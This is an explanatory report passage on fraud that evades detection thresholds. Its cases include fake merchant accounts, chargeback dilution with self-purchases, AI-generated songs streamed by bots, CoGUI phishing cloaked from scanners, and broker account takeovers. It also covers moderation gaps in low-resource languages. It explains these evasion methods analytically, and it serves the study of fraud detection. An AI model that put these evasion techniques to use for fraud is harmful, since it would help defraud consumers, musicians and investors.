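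The people behind the scheme invented more than 100 companies with names like those of real firms nearby. They used the real firms' tax numbers, rented office addresses in the same area, and set up websites that appeared to sell goods such as office supplies. They listed stolen identities as the companies' owners, after running credit checks on them. The fake companies then applied for merchant accounts, which let a business charge cards.

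To collect the money, the fraudsters sent spam emails advertising a job as a US finance manager. At least 14 people took it. They formed 16 companies and opened at least 323 bank accounts in the companies' names (the total from the FTC's list). They then wired the money to Eastern Europe and Central Asia for a commission of 5% to 10%.

Cardholders who noticed the charge found a toll-free number beside it on their statement, but the line was either disconnected or played a recording asking for a detailed message, and nobody called back. Computerwoche's *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies* gives a slightly lower total of $9.5 million on 1.35 million cards, or about $7 each. Victims noticed only 78,724 of the charges, and about 94% went uncontested. Just over 1,000 people complained to the FTC, about one for every 1,300 cards.

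A lack of complaints can't be the whole explanation, however. The FTC uncovered 116 fake merchant accounts, so the 78,724 noticed charges average about 680 per account, and a rule that reacted to five complaints would have caught nearly all the accounts. Another reason, according to Gartner analyst Avivah Litan at the time, was that most fraud-detection systems wouldn't pick up anything under $10. The complaints were probably also scattered across the banks that issued the cards, so each bank would have seen only a few small disputes.

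The payment processor First Data could see nearly the whole scheme, because it had provided 110 of the 116 merchant accounts. The fraudsters worked hard to keep it from linking the accounts, for example by logging in from internet addresses close to each fake office. But the toll-free numbers all forwarded to a mobile number registered in Belarus, and the money all went to the same 16 companies. First Data cooperated with the investigation but would not comment on any changes to its vetting.

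The court froze the assets of the 16 companies and halted the charges until trial. The FTC noted that its complaint was an allegation and that the court had made no final ruling. The agency had not identified the organisers, and its lawyer, Steve Wernikoff, said that nothing would stop them from starting again. Building more than 100 fake companies by hand took patience, but AI could now write the websites and answer the toll-free numbers. Someone would still have to recruit the people who opened the bank accounts.

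### Keeping a complaint rate down

A platform or processor can also review accounts based on their complaint rate. Banks and card networks watch a merchant's chargeback rate, the share of its sales that customers dispute and get reversed. Splitting sales among several accounts is less effective against a rate than against a count. If customers dispute 3% of a merchant's sales, the rate stays at about 3% when the merchant divides those sales among ten accounts. But the smaller accounts may still avoid review if the rule also requires a minimum number of disputes.

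The merchant can instead lower its dispute rate by buying its own products. With 30 disputes in 1,000 sales, the rate is 3%. If the merchant then makes 2,000 purchases with prepaid cards, which sellers call "friendlies", it has 30 disputes in 3,000 sales and the rate falls to 1%.

This trick came up in *Federal Trade Commission v. Cardflex, Inc* (2026), a contempt ruling by the US District Court for the District of Nevada against a payment processor now called Cliq. Under a 2015 court order, Cliq had to investigate certain high-risk clients once their chargeback rate passed 1%, then either drop them or explain in a written report why it was keeping them. One such client sold dietary supplements deceptively through a string of shell companies, and its rate exceeded 1% every month from February 2021 to December 2022. In March 2021 the client admitted to Cliq that it was running friendlies,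 but Cliq went on to process more than $36 million for it.

Cliq's bank told it to drop another supplement seller. Cliq begged the bank to reconsider, because it would lose 20% of its business by dropping this seller and one other. The seller came back under the names of other companies. Its chargeback rate reached 18.4% in one month. When Cliq closed one of the seller's accounts, it let the seller move the sales to others, and sometimes delayed the closure until a replacement was ready.

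Over the whole period Cliq identified 168 merchants that had passed the order's thresholds and failed to investigate 77 of them. It argued that it had largely complied and blamed many of the high rates on the pandemic, but the judge disagreed and fined it $6.5 million of the nearly $53 million the FTC had requested. AI played no part in the case, and the sums were large. The complaints did push merchants past the thresholds, but the fraud continued because Cliq earned money from the accounts it was supposed to close.

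### Billions of plays, spread over AI songs

The case of Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, shows how AI can help someone keep their activity below the level that draws scrutiny. Streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music set aside part of their revenue for royalties and divide it according to how often people play each song, so anyone who fakes plays takes a little money from every genuine songwriter and performer. A play usually earns less than a cent.

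The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) alleges that Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to open streaming accounts with them, up to 10,000 at a time. Software on rented cloud computers then played his songs around the clock. In an October 2017 email to himself, he calculated that 1,040 accounts each playing 636 songs a day would produce 661,440 plays. At half a cent each, that was $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

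He didn't have enough songs. With a catalogue of 100 songs, 661,440 plays a day would be about 6,600 per song, which would stand out. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in 2019. He had tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

In 2018 Smith began working with the head of an AI music company. Under a contract signed in February 2019, the company supplied 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue. Smith gave the songs random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to invented artists such as "Calm Baseball". If the plays in his 2017 calculation were spread over 100,000 songs, each song would get about seven a day.

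In one month of 2023, Smith's bots generated 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Prosecutors put the catalogue at hundreds of thousands of songs. If it held 200,000, each song averaged about 400 plays that month. In 2024 Smith boasted of 4 billion plays and $12 million since 2019, or 0.3 cents a play, so each song would have earned about $1.20 that month. Nobody would pay an employee to investigate so small a sum. Hardly anyone would have complained either, because the listeners were bots and each real musician lost too little to notice.

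Companies had caught him early on, when he had fewer songs. A distributor warned him about one song in March 2018 and planned to remove his releases that October after several reports of abuse. In March 2019 a streaming platform concluded that he had committed fraud. In his denial, he referred to "my two albums", which suggests that the platform had flagged his own music rather than the AI catalogue. He went on to collect millions more. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects certain songwriting royalties from all US streaming platforms and pays them out, stopped his payments and confronted him. Because it receives data from every platform, it could see more of the scheme than any single service.

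AI gave him enough songs, but he still had to buy accounts and make it look as if thousands of different people were paying for them. He spent about $1.3 million of his royalties on this between 2020 and 2023. Other fraudsters have since copied the approach. They upload millions of AI songs and play each one just a few thousand times, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

Prosecutors charged Smith with three offences and put his takings at over $10 million. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. He also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*). *Music industry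 welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Smith's lawyers argued the scheme had no real impact on any artist or songwriter, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed. The lawyers may have been right that no single musician lost much, and that is a large part of why the scheme lasted until 2024.

### Who complains

The 2% reporting rate in the calculation above was an assumption, and real rates vary widely. In the EU survey described earlier, 15% of fraud victims had told the police. In the card-charge case, fewer than 0.1% of victims complained to the FTC.

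Whether a victim reports a fraud can depend on the chance of getting the money back as well as the size of the loss. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle. In 2023, the banks reimbursed customers only 12% of the time when a scammer had persuaded them to send the payment, and 38% of the time when someone else had made the payment without permission, down from 62% in 2019. At the 12% rate, claiming back a $70 delivery fee is worth $8.40 on average, and plenty of people would not spend half an hour on the phone for that.

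Differences in reporting between communities are harder to measure, because a place with few complaints may have few victims or many victims who don't complain. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020), by FTC economist Devesh Raval, separates the two using customer records from several FTC cases against dishonest companies. The records show where victims lived whether or not they complained, so Raval could compare those places with the places that complaints came from. Residents of areas with large Black or Hispanic populations filed fewer complaints than the number of victims there would predict. The method covers only frauds that the FTC had already found, so it can't show how people respond to scams the agency doesn't know about.

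Even modest differences in reporting rates have a large effect on small campaigns. A campaign with ten victims reaches five reports only if at least half of them complain, so the chance falls roughly with the fifth power of the reporting rate. It is about one in 600 where 10% of victims report, one in 1.35 million where 2% do, and about 30 times smaller again where 1% do. If, for example, a reporting form exists only in a foreign language and that halves the number of reports, a platform's trigger could become almost useless there even though it still works elsewhere.

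### After somebody reports

A report counts only if the platform accepts it. If a platform ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid scam reports, as Meta's staff estimated it did with one kind in 2023, the campaign with 1,000 victims and 20 reports would have less than one accepted report on average and about a one in 700 chance of reaching five. At that rate, the scammer would gain little from splitting the campaign, because it would almost always survive whole.

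Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. It found 12,400 of them eligible and decided over 10,200, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Appeals Centre Europe Report Points to Gaps in Social Media Scam Moderation*. Where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was nearly two-thirds for content that platforms had left up and 80% for scams, the highest for any type of content.

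The scam figure comes from the 45 decisions mentioned earlier, all from the first three months of 2026, because the centre only began accepting such disputes in December. People probably dispute the clearest cases, so 80% overstates how often platforms get scam reports wrong in general. Even so, platforms left these scams up after somebody had spotted and challenged them.

Few cases get this far, with only 45 decisions across the whole EU. Someone has to recognise the scam, report it, learn that the platform has rejected the report, know that the centre exists and think it is worth the effort. Somebody who has lost a delivery fee seems unlikely to do all this. Banks and consumer groups have more reason to, and some have started bringing disputes. Because they hear from many victims, they may also notice when 20 complaints about 20 different listings concern the same scammer.

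### Estimating what nobody reported

US consumers told the FTC they lost $12 billion to fraud in 2024 and $15.9 billion in 2025. After adjusting for under-reporting, the FTC estimated that the true cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion, as Satyam and colleagues note. At that upper estimate, people reported only about one dollar in every 16 they lost that year.

The estimate depends heavily on how often people report large losses. Suppose, to take invented figures, that $3 billion of the reported $12 billion came from small losses and $9 billion from large ones. If victims report 6% of the money they lose in both groups, the true total is $200 billion. If they report half of the money in large losses, the total drops to $68 billion. Small losses make up $50 billion of the total in both cases. The wide uncertainty in the total could therefore come mostly from a small number of people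 with large losses, and we would not necessarily learn much about small frauds from a more accurate total.

A national estimate also doesn't show where the hidden fraud is. Multiplying every complaint by 16 raises the total but keeps every place and group in the same order, so those that complain least still appear to have the least fraud. For example, applying one multiplier to Luxembourg and Romania would leave the misleading twelvefold gap in their police reports unchanged.

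## Gaps in moderation across languages

Even when no victim complains, a platform may catch a scam because its software flags the wording or a moderator happens to read it. Both depend on how well the platform handles the language, which varies widely.

### Why classifiers do worse in low-resource languages

The classifiers that platforms use to score posts learn from examples that people have labelled. They split each post into short pieces called tokens and learn which combinations of tokens go with which label.

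For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 AI experts about what goes wrong with this process in Tamil, Swahili, Quechua (a group of Andean languages) and Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of north-west Africa). Fifteen were native speakers of one of these languages, and a few had worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

The gaps start with a shortage of good training examples. Academics used to collect posts from social media sites, but Meta, X and Reddit have since restricted access. The companies have the posts but often don't pay enough people to label them, so they rely on machine translations and old texts. Quechua researchers complained that companies relied on outdated Bible translations and colonial-era documents. Those texts probably contain very few loan offers, so a model trained on them has little to learn from about loan scams in Quechua.

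The next problem is how models split words into tokens. Most multilingual models use tokens based on which letters often occur together. This suits English, which has a lot of text and fairly simple words, but Quechua packs much more into a word. *Rimanqakuma* means "they will definitely speak", and it consists of *rima* (speak), *nqa* (the future) and *kuma* (emphasis). A model that has seen little Quechua may cut the word in the wrong places. It then gets meaningless fragments, and what it learns about one form of a verb doesn't carry over to the others. One Quechua linguist reported much better results from a tokeniser built on the language's grammar.

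Many people also mix languages within a sentence, or write their own language in Latin letters. Language-detection tools often mistake such posts for English, or confuse a mixture of Tamil and English with a mixture of Kannada and English. A post can therefore go to the wrong classifier or moderator. Dialects also confuse the people who label posts. One expert cited *mathikkalla*, which means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in others. Labellers from different regions will disagree about the same post, but training usually keeps only one label.

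Some people disguise words to evade moderation. Fulcrum's *When AI Becomes Less Intelligent Beyond the English-speaking World* describes a Facebook post in a mixture of Thai, English and symbols, which Thai readers can easily recognise as an advertisement for an administrative job handling accounts and payments for a "grey" (illicit) business. A keyword filter compares strings of characters, so swapping one letter for a symbol defeats it. A classifier does little better if the odd spelling breaks into tokens it has never seen in text labelled "illegal". Somebody who reads Thai has to notice the new spelling and label it, and by then the recruiters may have changed it again.

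That makes native-speaking moderators important even where moderation is mostly automated. Human reviewers supply the labels that the software learns from. Before Meta fully launches a new classifier, they also check what it would have done, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). A language with few moderators gets fewer labels and less checking. One industry interviewee told Shahid and colleagues that their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't understand.

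The interviews are good evidence of how classifiers fail, but they don't measure how often. They also predate the best current models, which probably handle mixed languages and odd spellings better.

### Four languages compared

In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) studied the same four languages from the perspective of users and moderators. They work for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit that campaigns for digital rights. Over 18 months they interviewed 69 people, including moderators and company staff, surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, and held roundtables with 39 language-technology experts. Elswah worked on both projects, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

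Moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which allows about 30 to 40 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Many of those items were in dialects or from countries that the moderator didn't know well. Some moderators in the Tamil study reviewed posts that software had translated into English, without knowing the original language. A representative of one company said the company sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Former Quechua moderators recalled harmful posts that stayed up because the words had no Spanish equivalent, so there was no clear rule to apply.

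A policy lead at one US company described a "coverage model" in which staff considered adapting enforcement to a particular language only during a crisis or under government pressure. Delivery-fee scams seem unlikely to cause a crisis or draw government pressure.

Ordinary users have noticed the gaps. Several Quechua speakers told the researchers that if they expected a platform to remove something in Spanish, they posted it in Quechua. This is direct evidence that people will switch languages to avoid moderation, although these users wanted to speak freely. The next section considers whether fraudsters have done the same.

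The survey mostly points to a different problem, which is that platforms remove too much. Of the Tamil respondents, 58% said a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Kiswahili (Swahili). Local partner organisations distributed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical, and there was no English-speaking comparison group. We therefore can't tell whether Tamil speakers lose more posts than Americans do. But Tamil respondents were also the most likely to say that platforms ignored their reports, and a weak moderation system can easily remove too much and too little at the same time.

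### What the platforms report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. For the first half of 2025, Meta reported what percentage of the Facebook posts its software acted on were later restored. The figures below cover nine of the 24 languages, including those with the highest and lowest percentages.

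| Language | Automated actions later reversed |
|---|---|
| Slovenian | 5.9% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| Estonian | 6.4% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| French | 15.7% |
| German | 18.5% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Maltese | 24.7% |

Language size alone doesn't explain the rates in this table. Maltese does badly, as its size would suggest, but Slovenian has the lowest rate of all 24 languages, and Italian does worse than its size would suggest. The Slovenian classifiers may be good, but Meta may also let its software act only on the most obvious cases in Slovenian, or fewer Slovenes may appeal. Meta notes that some errors never lead to a restored post, and that posts are sometimes restored even though removing them wasn't an error.

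The rate in the table covers only what the software acted on, so it is closer to precision, the share of removals that were correct. A classifier that removed one blatant scam a year and missed a thousand others would score perfectly. To find out how exposed Slovenes are to scams, we would need the software's recall, the share of all rule-breaking posts that it catches.

Since the second half of 2025, platforms have had to report accuracy, precision and recall using a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports from eight large platforms. Only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X gave figures by language, and X covered just seven languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

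Facebook's overall figures were 1.00 for accuracy, 0.96 for precision and 0.52 for recall. Accuracy can be this high while recall is low because most posts break no rules. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, and the software removes 520 of them plus 22 innocent ones, it misses nearly half of the bad posts but still makes the right decision on 99.95% of the million. Accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging how much gets through.

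The recall figures are hard to compare between companies. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for ads, which would mean that its software misses nearly everything in users' content and almost nothing in ads. A difference in how YouTube calculated the figures seems likelier than a real difference of that size. The EU's wording may add to the problem. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), the rules ask for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but calculating recall also requires checking a sample of the remaining content for scams that the software missed.

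Meta's human moderation staff in the EU fell by nearly a quarter, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its report on the first half of the year, according to Social Media Today. The publication suggested that Meta's move towards AI tools could be part of the reason. The totals don't show which languages lost moderators, and small teams have few people to lose. X had already reported having no moderators for some national languages.

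Human moderators matter more for fraud than for many other violations. In the first half of 2025, software made 99% of Facebook's spam removals in the EU but only 54% of its removals of ordinary posts for fraud. On Marketplace, software made 17% of the fraud removals (13,984 of 82,142). People presumably made the rest, so catching a fake listing in Slovene may depend more on how many moderators can read Slovene than on how good the classifier is.

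### English-trained detectors and Japanese phishing

Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui, in *PhishLLM* (2026), tested whether fraud detection carries over from one language to another. They adapted two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B, using 20 real Japanese phishing emails, then had the models write more emails. After cleaning, they had 9,159 machine-written Japanese emails about banks, deliveries, taxes, social insurance and online payments, 61% of them phishing.

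They then trained six detectors on English and Japanese emails, varying the Japanese share from none to half, and tested them on Japanese emails held back from training.

| Japanese share of training emails | Accuracy on Japanese emails (range across six detectors) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 42–55% |
| 10% | 76–89% |
| 50% | 76–95% |

Without any examples of phishing or legitimate emails in Japanese, the detectors did worse than a program that called every email phishing, which would have been right about 61% of the time. This happened even though four of the models were multilingual and two were built specifically for Japanese.

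The experiment probably exaggerates the improvement at 10%. Judging by the dataset's totals, the adapted models wrote all the phishing emails and the unadapted ones wrote all the legitimate emails, so a detector could score well by learning to tell the two kinds of model apart. Meléndez and colleagues also left in notes at the end of some phishing emails saying they were simulations. Detecting real Japanese phishing might take many more examples.

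Japanese also has far more digital text than Quechua or Tamil. The detectors' failure shows that a language with plenty of text can be poorly protected if nobody has collected examples of scams in that language. This gap is easier to fix than a general lack of text, and a bank or a national fraud agency could supply the examples.

### How much of this applies to fraud

Apart from the Japanese test, most of this research concerns hate speech, harassment and the wrongful removal of legitimate posts. Some of it clearly applies to fraud too, because poor tokenization, misidentified languages and a lack of moderators will hamper any system that has to read the text.

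Reading the text helps less with many scams than with slurs, which are harmful because of what they say. A listing for a sofa that doesn't exist can be word for word the same as an honest one, so even a fluent Slovene moderator couldn't tell them apart by reading them. The better clues are often outside the text, such as the same photo appearing in listings from ten towns, and software can check for those in any language. Meta's matching tools look for copies of known images and web addresses as well as text.

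Scams also vary less between languages than hate speech, which depends so heavily on local history that the experts in both studies put great weight on local knowledge. A fake investment offer in Slovene probably resembles one that the platform has already removed in German, so a multilingual model can use the earlier example to help detect it. Fraudsters are less able to disguise their messages, too. The Thai job advert could use coded language because it was meant for people who knew the code, but a scam aimed at strangers has to make sense to them, although it can still use odd spellings that people can read.

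Wrongful removals mostly hurt honest users. But they could also help fraudsters if a company that can't check its mistakes in some language decides to remove less content in that language.

*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined 33.8 million Facebook ads to see whether the company detected political ads that advertisers hadn't declared. Worldwide, it missed 61% more of them than it detected. Among pages that were clearly political, the miss rate in some countries was up to 53 times the US rate. The audit covered political ads rather than fraud, and Facebook's systems have changed a lot since then, but it shows that one company applying one policy to paid ads had very large differences in detection between countries.

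### Can language models close the gap?

The best reason to expect these gaps to close is that AI models can now read many languages. Keeping one Slovene speaker on duty around the clock takes four or five full-time employees, however few Slovene posts there are, but a language model can be run only when there is a post to read. Squire's experiment generated both sides of a scam conversation for about 1.5 cents, and reading one listing should cost less than that. A thousand listings, about what a busy moderator handles in a day, would therefore cost under $15 to read in any language.

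A model's skill in a language also tends to help both scammers and the platforms trying to stop them. A model that writes convincing Slovene can generally read it, and one that struggles with Quechua is less useful to a scammer working in Quechua. But scammers still have an advantage, because they need only one good script and can pay a native speaker to correct it, while the platform has to judge everything people post, including slang and misspellings.

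Elswah and colleagues found that some companies had already moved to automated moderation systems, including large language models, for Quechua as well as Spanish. Many of the language experts they spoke to were surprised, because they didn't think the technology was ready for Quechua. That was in 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

It is harder than it should be to establish how well models now perform in each language. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, published since 2019, 27 of which tested safety. They found that the benchmarks often relied on prompts translated from English and made limited use of local categories of harm. Translated prompts can make a model look better than it is. They tend to be tidy and grammatical, so a model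 can do well on them and still fail on the mixed Thai of the job advert.

Another common practice was to report an average that hides the differences between languages. Suppose a model scores 96% in 29 languages and 66% in a thirtieth. The average is 95%, but a fraudster looking for the weak spot would choose the thirtieth. Mustafa and Wu recommend reporting results for each language separately, using text by native speakers, and including dialects and mixed-language posts.

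A high multilingual score is weak evidence that current models moderate well in small languages, though none of this shows that they moderate badly. The score is even weaker evidence that they catch scams, because the tests concentrate on harmful content in general and a scam's wording may be harmless.

Outside researchers are poorly placed to fill the gap. Mukherjee, Elswah and Abidin edited a special journal issue on online safety outside the West, which they describe in *Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026). They received 59 proposals, 11 of them about content moderation, but none of those 11 became a published paper. The main weakness of these proposals was that the researchers had too little access to platform data.

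The platforms have the data, and they could pay native speakers to check a random sample of a model's decisions in each language, including decisions to leave posts up. A few hundred posts would be enough to reveal a serious weakness in how the model judges posts, but they may include too few scams to estimate how many get through. Without such checks, a company could replace its last few Slovene moderators with a model and see its reported error rate fall because nobody was left to notice the mistakes.

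## Whether scams have spread into languages they used to avoid

Some Quechua speakers switch from Spanish to Quechua to get a post past the moderators. To find out whether fraudsters also switch languages, someone has to count scams by language. The email-security company Proofpoint has done this for Japanese.

Proofpoint detected a record 770 million scam emails worldwide in May 2025, up from between 100 and 200 million a month before 2025. About 240 million of the May emails contained data on the sender, and 81.4% of those targeted Japanese speakers, according to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May*. Yukimi Sota of Proofpoint Japan attributed the increase to generative AI, because unnatural wording used to give fraudulent emails away. In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's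 chief strategy officer, said phishing in Japanese was rare for years because attackers couldn't write the language or follow its customs, and that ChatGPT now does both for them.

### How much of the surge was Japanese

The 81.4% figure is based only on emails with sender data, which make up less than a third of the 770 million. It represents about 195 million emails aimed at Japan. Japan's share of all 770 million was about 81% if the emails without sender data were like the rest, and 25% if none of them were aimed at Japan.

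"Targeted" is also a loose word for mail sent in such quantities. Duncan (2026), in *Japanese-Language Phishing Emails*, a post for the SANS Internet Storm Center, writes that his blog's addresses have received Japanese phishing for at least a year, although he isn't Japanese. He supposes the addresses ended up on the senders' list.

Even so, the surge was real. At the lowest estimate, Japan received about as many scam emails in one month as Proofpoint used to count for the whole world. The Japanese phishing also seems to have added to attacks on other countries rather than replaced them. If the 240 million emails were representative, about 143 million of May's total were aimed at other countries, which is within the old worldwide range.

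### One phishing kit

Much of this mail came from users of a single phishing kit, which is ready-made software for running fake login pages. Proofpoint's *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* reports that the kit, CoGUI, had been in use since at least October 2024. Its users sent emails that appeared to come from Amazon, the payment app PayPay, a bank or the tax agency. When someone clicked the link, the kit checked their location, browser language and device. Visitors who matched the target profile saw a fake page that asked for their password and often their card details. The kit sent everyone else to the real company's website, which helped hide the fake page from automated scanners.

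Proofpoint counted about 50 campaigns a month that used the CoGUI phishing kit, with 172 million messages in January 2025. The total passed 580 million from January through April, according to SC Media's *Extensive credential theft conducted by new CoGUI phishing kit*. Proofpoint thinks several groups used the kit, most of them probably Chinese-speaking. Sota said that most email scams aimed at Japan used one Chinese-language program, and that their number fell sharply around the Lunar New Year. In the conference talk *Beyond CoGUI*, the researcher Lime connects the kit to FishingMaster, a phishing-as-a-service business.

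AI does not easily explain why so much of the phishing mail went to Japan. ChatGPT also writes Korean and Polish, so if it had simply removed the language barrier, phishing should have surged in many languages. A popular phishing kit built for Japan is a much better explanation.

### Did AI open the Japanese market?

The surge consisted mainly of mass mail about Amazon accounts, and language was never a large expense for phishing on that scale. January's 172 million messages were spread over 50 campaigns, or about 3.4 million each, so paying a translator $50 per campaign would add less than two thousandths of a cent to the cost of a message. Kalember's example was a different kind of fraud, in which someone poses as a supplier to a school district and asks to change the billing details. That takes a believable letter to one stranger and perhaps further correspondence, so AI probably helps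 much more there.

The timing doesn't fit well either. Japan's Council of Anti-Phishing, an industry body, received 55,787 phishing reports from the public in 2019, 968,832 in 2022 and 2,454,297 in 2025, according to a slide deck by the chair of its steering committee (加藤 [Katō], 2026, *フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策*, "The current state of phishing fraud and countermeasures"). ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so reports grew 17-fold in the three years before it and 2.5-fold in the three years after, although the later increase was larger in absolute terms. Proofpoint writes in its report on CoGUI that high-volume phishing of Japan "is not new", citing its own research from 2020, and doesn't attribute the surge to generative AI.

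Proofpoint also has a commercial interest in the explanation, since it sells protection against AI-written email, though that doesn't make the claim wrong. In Computer Weekly's *Proofpoint bets on APAC growth amid spike in AI-driven threats*, its regional head said that generative AI had ended badly written phishing emails, with Japan as the leading example. The company was aiming to grow up to four times as fast in Asia-Pacific as it did globally.

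Some attackers do use AI. The Council of Anti-Phishing Japan's monthly report, *2026/09 フィッシング報告状況* (2026), describes emails the Council received in September 2026 in which the senders had left what looked like their instructions to an AI model. It also describes many emails as too unnatural to fool a person, with phrases that no company would use to a customer or with the subject line running backwards. If messages this bad are still worth sending, fluent Japanese can't have been the only thing that mattered.

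How much mail gets through also matters. Spamhaus, which tracks sources of spam, suggested that phishing from two Chinese telecom networks continued because Japanese email providers were slow to adopt better filters. Some providers even forward spam, and attackers seem to route messages through them to make the mail look more trustworthy. Reports to the Council dropped sharply in February 2026 after hijacked home internet connections and botnets (networks of infected computers) were disabled. The share of phishing mail that came from China, probably through such connections, fell from 69.7% to 5.2%. The volume fell because the attackers lost sending capacity, although they could write Japanese as well as before.

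### Turning passwords into money

The most damaging part of the Japanese surge relied on a new way to cash out. Japanese brokers had tightened their identity checks on withdrawals, so a thief with a stolen password couldn't take the money out, but at many brokers a password was enough to trade. As 加藤 explains, the attackers first bought shares in a cheap, thinly traded company through their own accounts. They then logged in to victims' accounts, sold the victims' holdings and used the proceeds to buy the same company's shares at a high price, in trades that looked ordinary. The price rose, and the attackers sold their own shares at a profit.

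The table shows how quickly break-ins at Japan's online brokers rose and fell. The figures are from the Financial Services Agency's *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026). The yen amounts are the value of the shares that attackers traded, and victims' losses were smaller.

| Month | Break-ins that led to trades | Shares sold | Shares bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 69 | ¥0.2 billion | ¥0.1 billion |
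| April 2025 | 3,027 | ¥162.5 billion | ¥142.3 billion |
| October 2025 | 375 | ¥11.1 billion | ¥10.0 billion |
| March 2026 | 121 | ¥15.9 billion | ¥14.5 billion |
| June 2026 | 102 | ¥0.7 billion | ¥0.4 billion |

There were 10,598 such break-ins over these 18 months. The finance journalist Kirui reported the agency's warning that some unauthorised trades might not have come to light. Proofpoint saw more finance-themed CoGUI emails in April 2025 but couldn't confirm that the kit's users were behind the trades. If they were, the kit suited the target, because it worked best where a password was enough. Unlike most popular phishing services, it didn't seem to collect the one-time codes that many companies require as well as a password.

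Other losses in Japan grew less than reports of phishing, which rose by 43% in 2025. Losses from misused credit cards fell from ¥55.5 billion to about ¥51 billion. Fraudulent online bank transfers reached a record of about ¥10.4 billion, according to China Daily's *Record $65 million lost in online banking fraud in Japan in 2025* (2026). Companies accounted for the rise, as their losses more than quadrupled to ¥4.7 billion. Subtracting company losses from the totals suggests that individuals lost about ¥5.7 billion, down from roughly ¥7.5 billion the year before.

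Language may have mattered most in the attacks on companies. In the voice phishing that 加藤 describes, a caller claiming to be from a bank phones a company's main number and asks for the email address of the person who handles its accounts. The caller then stays on the line while that person types a password and one-time code into a fake site. This takes a live conversation in good Japanese. 加藤 dates the increase to autumn 2024 in the slides but doesn't say whether people or AI voices made the calls.

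### Japan since the peak

By autumn 2026 there was much less phishing than in 2025, though it was rising again. Reports to the Council fell for three straight months, to 66,119 in July, according to Security NEXT's *フィッシング攻撃の報告数は減少* (2026). They then rose to 94,661 in September, still less than half of 2025's monthly average of about 204,500. Most phishing sent to the Council's test address that month came from cloud services in the United States and Singapore, so the attackers had found new ways to send it.

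In September, the Council received no reports of emails impersonating brokers to steal passwords. Fraudsters posing as brokers were instead inviting people to seminars and chat groups. In mid-November, the Council urgently warned that the password-stealing emails were increasing again, some of them disguised as requests to set up a safer login (INTERNET Watch, *証券会社をかたるフィッシングに注意、「パスワード流出」や「パスキー設定要請」を装う手口も！*, 2026).

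Japan is a poor example of a market that few people watch. It is a rich country of more than 120 million people, with an active regulator and a council that received nearly 2.5 million phishing reports in a year. Its language may once have kept some foreign criminals out, as Proofpoint believes, but they had a lucrative target once they could get past that barrier. The case shows that fraud can surge when a market loses a protection, but not that fraudsters seek out places nobody watches, although weak filtering at some email providers may have helped them.

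### South Africa and isiZulu

In South Africa, the quality of AI-written text varies much more between languages. In the 2022 census, 15.1 million people spoke isiZulu at home and 5.4 million spoke English. Yet Gibson (2026) writes in *What scammers still can't fake in isiZulu* that the next scam message to reach a South African phone will "almost certainly" be in English. The article draws mainly on Anna Collard of KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, and gives no count of messages by language. It also quotes a Microsoft security adviser who said in October 2025 that attackers in Africa were already using AI to tailor phishing to local languages.

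If the claim is roughly right, one possible reason is that AI models write worse in African languages. AfroBench, which tested models in 64 of these languages, found that they did much worse on most tasks than they did in English. That could well put off a foreign scammer who needs to hold a long chat or phone call in isiZulu. It matters less for a two-line text message about a parcel, which needs correcting only once. Some scammers are also native speakers. Gibson notes that a scam centre in Johannesburg or Durban employs people who speak isiZulu and Afrikaans, so those centres could have written in either language long before chatbots.

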